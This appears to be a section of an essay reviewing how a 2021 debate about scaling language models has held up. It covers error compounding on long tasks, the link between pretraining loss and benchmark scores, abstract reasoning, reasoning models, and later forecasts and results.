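When p is close to one, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes H about ten times longer. Progress can therefore look slow on a test of short questions while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

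Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model is given a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total. They used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for significantly longer, but even the best one fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

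If a larger model only averaged away random errors, combining many answers from a smaller model should have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues tried this, and it did not reproduce the gains from size. This makes the simplest version of the de-noising explanation doubtful, though a large network might still average out errors internally in a way that voting on finished answers can't replicate.

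The experiments also confirmed janus's remark about mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors on later turns, and making the models larger did not fix this. Reasoning models did not have this problem. They are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. When all the words were given in a single turn, the large models that answered immediately could handle at most six words, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, handled 2,176. Much of the improvement on long tasks has therefore come from a change in training that neither side of the 2021 argument counted as scale.

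Real tasks don't follow the formula closely, because accuracy per step is not constant. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than the work within each step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes web tasks on which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of interaction, mainly because the agents lost track of their goal. Models can therefore fail long tasks more often than independent steps would imply, though they can also fail less often if they notice and correct their errors, which the formula assumes never happens.

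### Whether loss predicts downstream scores

The enthusiasts' fourth step would be much stronger if someone could forecast an unbuilt model's abilities from its loss or compute. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also accurately predicted how often it would solve a set of programming exercises, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute.

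The programming forecast covered only exercises that every model in the comparison, including the small ones, had solved at least once in many attempts. The researchers needed this restriction because they were extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm. They were therefore predicting how much more reliably GPT-4 would do things that small models could occasionally do. That is de-noising, and it was regular enough to forecast across a factor of a thousand. The method could not make predictions about exercises that the small models never solved.

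A month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese, writing on LessWrong from outside OpenAI, forecast its score on the MMLU exam. McAleese fitted a straight line to earlier models' losses and MMLU scores, estimated GPT-4's loss, and predicted 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. McAleese described this as an error of about 8%, but a commenter pointed out that the forecast implied roughly 20% wrong answers, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%. Part of the error probably came from the inputs, since McAleese's estimate of the training compute was only about a quarter of Epoch AI's. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, so even this rough method predicted most of the 42.5-point gain.

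Scores on single tasks are much less orderly than scores on MMLU, which averages over many subjects. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in method could also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which had used fewer answer choices. But some of the disorder comes from limited data. One study found no trend on the reading test BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, and the trend became clearer with a wider range.

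Loss may still reveal a lot about how two existing models compare. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier findings that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Those abilities can still be hard to predict, so a forecaster needs some record of how scores have changed so far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

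The link between loss and ability weakens once developers go beyond pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies use perplexity, another form of the loss, as a shared measure of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) objects that two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

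Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose about half as fast over time as the scores of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this also holds for leading companies' private models. If it does, forecasts of ability based on pretraining loss alone will tend to be too low, because they will miss a large part of the improvement.

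## What the essay expected of later models and what happened

nostalgebraist predicted that "little will come of" larger models' abstract reasoning, but hardly explained why in the essay. janus asked for the reasons in the comments, and nostalgebraist's reply describes what a model trained only to predict text might be missing.

### Abstract reasoning

janus had seen GPT-3 take up a situation that nobody had written about before and reach janus's own conclusions by the same steps. Those steps had counted as abstract reasoning when janus took them, so what were they in GPT-3? janus also pointed to Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, whose programs often ran. Codex had not changed nostalgebraist's mind. It did many separate things right, but none of them dependably.

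nostalgebraist's name for what the models were doing was "compressed memorization". Early in training, a model learns simple regularities such as grammar. These allow it to store a huge amount of its training text in compact form, and it responds to a new prompt by blending the many stored texts that resemble it. Superficial features of those texts cancel out in the blend, while deeper ones add up. A file-compression program can shrink a treatise on algebraic geometry without understanding any of it, and in the same way a model could appear to understand far more than it did.

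One example was GPT-3's erratic sorting of short lists. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure, only compressed memories of programming tutorials that showed short lists before and after sorting, because its ability to sort varied with the wording of the prompt while its command of English syntax was constant. janus concluded from the same scores that GPT-3 had learned to sort, but that some prompts failed to bring the ability out.

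nostalgebraist also compared GPT-3 with human thought, or at least with nostalgebraist's own. A "babbler" produces confident inner speech, and a "critic" interrupts to ask whether it makes sense or has obvious counterexamples. The critic throws most of it away. GPT-3 had only the babbler, and once it had written a bad argument, it had to carry on from there. nostalgebraist guessed that the critic would have to sit outside the language model, in a larger program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, works somewhat like this, combining a network's quick judgement of a position with a slower search through possible moves. A GPT model seemed poorly suited to running such a search internally, because it has a fixed number of layers and even simple procedures take up several of them. A large enough model would eventually have to learn real reasoning or stop improving. But nostalgebraist thought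 that models could gain so much from further memorization that this limit would stay hidden for a long time.

janus accepted many of these limits but did not think GPT itself had to overcome them. It could be the seed of a larger system built around it. janus refused to say publicly how to build one, which makes this side of the argument hard to test. One remark was more specific, though. janus had written that GPT cannot go back on a mistake unless the prompt gives it a way to do so.

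Reasoning models can catch their own errors, because their training rewards any written working that reaches a correct answer, including working in which the model notices an error and starts again. nostalgebraist was therefore right that the critic was missing and that it mattered. But the critic did not have to be a separate program, because one network can both write text and criticize it by adding its criticism to the text it is continuing. This also eases the problem of the fixed number of layers, because each new token gives the network another pass that can build on its earlier results. janus's seed is a fair description too, although janus had talked of a system built around the model, and much of what developers added was more training.

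Later models have produced major results in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that this one introduces a completely new code (a scheme for representing information so that errors can be detected). She had expected a more natural code to work, and called the new one "alien craziness". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic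 models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

A blend of stored texts is a poor explanation for a construction that specialists did not recognize. The model may have recombined known ideas, but mathematicians do that too. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. These results did not depend on lucky finds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among them and estimate very roughly that a result cost $100 to $1,000 of computing on average.

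Some of what nostalgebraist noticed in GPT-3 is still recognizable. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It included irrelevant citations and invoked earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule it out, although the proof passed a computer check.

### Failures that are rarer but "just as hard"

In nostalgebraist's experience, larger models kept going for longer before they stopped making sense, "and they fall just as hard". The essay's example is a GPT-3 text that begins as a near-copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. Its facts are all correct until the plot summary, which opens with a fan's dream that the dead headmaster Dumbledore is alive. Snape then accidentally breaks his own neck, and Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, who later turns up in the hospital wing. The summary breaks off and the text becomes a review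 recommending the film for its action and humour. nostalgebraist had to look through plenty of unobjectionable samples to find this one, but predicted that GPT-4 would still fail in this way, only a little less often.

nostalgebraist compared this to a known effect in mathematics. A square wave jumps between two values, and adding together enough smooth waves gives a close approximation to it. At any fixed point away from a jump, the error shrinks towards zero as more waves are added. Right beside each jump, however, the sum always overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Extra waves make the overshoot narrower without making it lower. Scale, on this view, makes a language model's failures rarer without making them any less absurd.

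A common way of measuring quality would miss this. gwern counted how many samples a reader had to go through to find one worth keeping. For poems, it was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five with GPT-3. nostalgebraist did not dispute the improvement, but objected that such a ratio leaves out what the bad samples are like. A student who gets half the questions in a maths test wrong probably learned only half the methods or got tired. A language model can get the same mark by failing at random, or by answering questions worded "solve for X" but not those worded "find X". It can also make one mistake and then keep repeating it, because a weak student's answers would continue that way. A mark of 50% is therefore much weaker evidence of what a model knows than of what a student knows.

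Five years later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently models answer easy questions. One of their 544 prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The scores of the five best models depended heavily on how much consistency the test demanded:

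| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one correct answer in four tries | 100% |
| Correct answers across repeated tries and all variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

These models can clearly do the tasks, but not every time, and nostalgebraist had seen the same inconsistency in GPT-3. Part of the drop is arithmetic. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

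The study is less informative about whether the remaining failures are as senseless as before. Kelly and colleagues used a question only if at least one of five models had already failed it and the failure looked absurd to people, so the results cannot show how typical absurd failures are. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. This partly reflects how many prompts contain images, but it looks more like a student's weakness in one subject than the patternless errors nostalgebraist described. The exam also uses only single questions, so it cannot show whether models still make mistakes like bringing Dumbledore back to life halfway through a long story.

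### Whether GPT-4 would be useful

Shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, nostalgebraist made a more testable forecast in *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful* (2022). The forecast was that, for at least a year after GPT-4's release, businesses would use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, such as marketing copy and some help with coding, and in roughly the same amounts. This was gloomier than the 2021 essay, which had expected larger models to automate routine language work and be "highly impactful".

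nostalgebraist refused to predict what GPT-4 would be able to do. GPT-3 had become a skilled translator at a smaller scale than it needed for simple arithmetic, so the order in which abilities appeared bore little relation to how hard they seemed. No GPT model could yet understand Morse code, but nostalgebraist saw no basis for saying whether GPT-4 would.

nostalgebraist's reasons for expecting little use were mostly about people. In the essay's view, OpenAI was excellent at research but poor at products, and tended to release a model and leave customers to work out what it was for, which nobody really knew. nostalgebraist imagined a company that sells nuclear fission through a control panel with thousands of unlabelled knobs, where each setting builds a different reactor at the customer's expense. Fission is enormously valuable, but few customers would find a setting that worked. The essay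 argued that the bottleneck was knowledge of how to use the models, not scale, and that GPT-3, used ideally, would already have been more useful than GPT-4 was going to be in practice.

nostalgebraist did not think ChatGPT's friendlier interface solved this. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade a model's answers and training makes highly graded kinds of answer more likely. The result was a model playing the part of an ideal assistant. Asked what it could do, it would improvise an answer, and the answer might be false. An ordinary office worker would try it, find that it did not work in any familiar sense, and go back to something else.

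At the end of the post, nostalgebraist proposed testing the prediction against OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024. Barring a few unlikely cases, nostalgebraist wrote, only one of the two would come true. Reuters had reported that month that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Nostalgebraist's prediction failed this test badly. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that ChatGPT alone had brought in about $700 million in 2023, and that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in total revenue for 2024.

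Of nostalgebraist's reasons, the one about the interface failed most clearly. OpenAI expected about $2.7 billion of the $3.7 billion to come from ChatGPT, the kind of product that was supposed to put ordinary users off. nostalgebraist was more accurate about what businesses would get. The post gave two examples of a transformed world, one in which the model writes publishable novels and one in which it does everything expected of a junior software developer. Neither happened in GPT-4's first year. In March 2025 nostalgebraist was still asking, in the title of a LessWrong post, "when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?"

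### How much of the progress was scale

The essay was about scaling up models that predict text. Today's best models are larger, but they also have better training data, better algorithms and a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their abilities do not directly show the effect of scale.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the closest thing to a public test. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and was not trained to reason at length. On the AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5, 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o, and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The gain over GPT-4o counts against the bold claim, even if some of it came from changes other than size, but training a small model to reason produced a much higher score.

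Pachocki's loss figures for OpenAI's models, published in November 2026, cover a longer period. They measure how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming natural logarithms. The probability is a geometric average.

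| Model | Loss | Fall since GPT-3.5 | Average probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 8% | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 23% | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 29–31% | 50–51% |

In 2020 gwern asked what another fall of about 30% would bring. Here a fall of 23% separates an early chatbot from a model that solves famous open problems, though the starting point and test data differ from gwern's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

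Much of the progress also happened while loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. In 2026 loss began to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's data as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the loss curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

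Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two capability indexes did not speed up at the same time, as they should have if falling loss directly set the pace of progress. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), at Anthropic, recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

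A faster fall in loss also doesn't have to come from scale alone. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. They combined training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from each year, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better models the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Their largest runs used about a 30,000th of GPT-3's compute, so the proportions may be different for leading models. Even so, a large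 share of the gains came from choosing better text and improving the methods, whereas the enthusiasts' argument had started from the premise that more compute and data would be enough without new ideas.

Pachocki still thinks the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. If he is right, reinforcement learning brought out reasoning that models like GPT-4o already had but that prompting did not reveal. nostalgebraist had made a similar argument about GPT-3, that a model will show what it can do only when training rewards it for doing so. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 at roughly the same loss fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if reinforcement learning had taught the model something new.

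nostalgebraist returned to the subject in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short comments that began in 2024. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's scores made a similar change in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI agents helping with the company's research. nostalgebraist saw a simpler possibility. Each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speed-up might just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.
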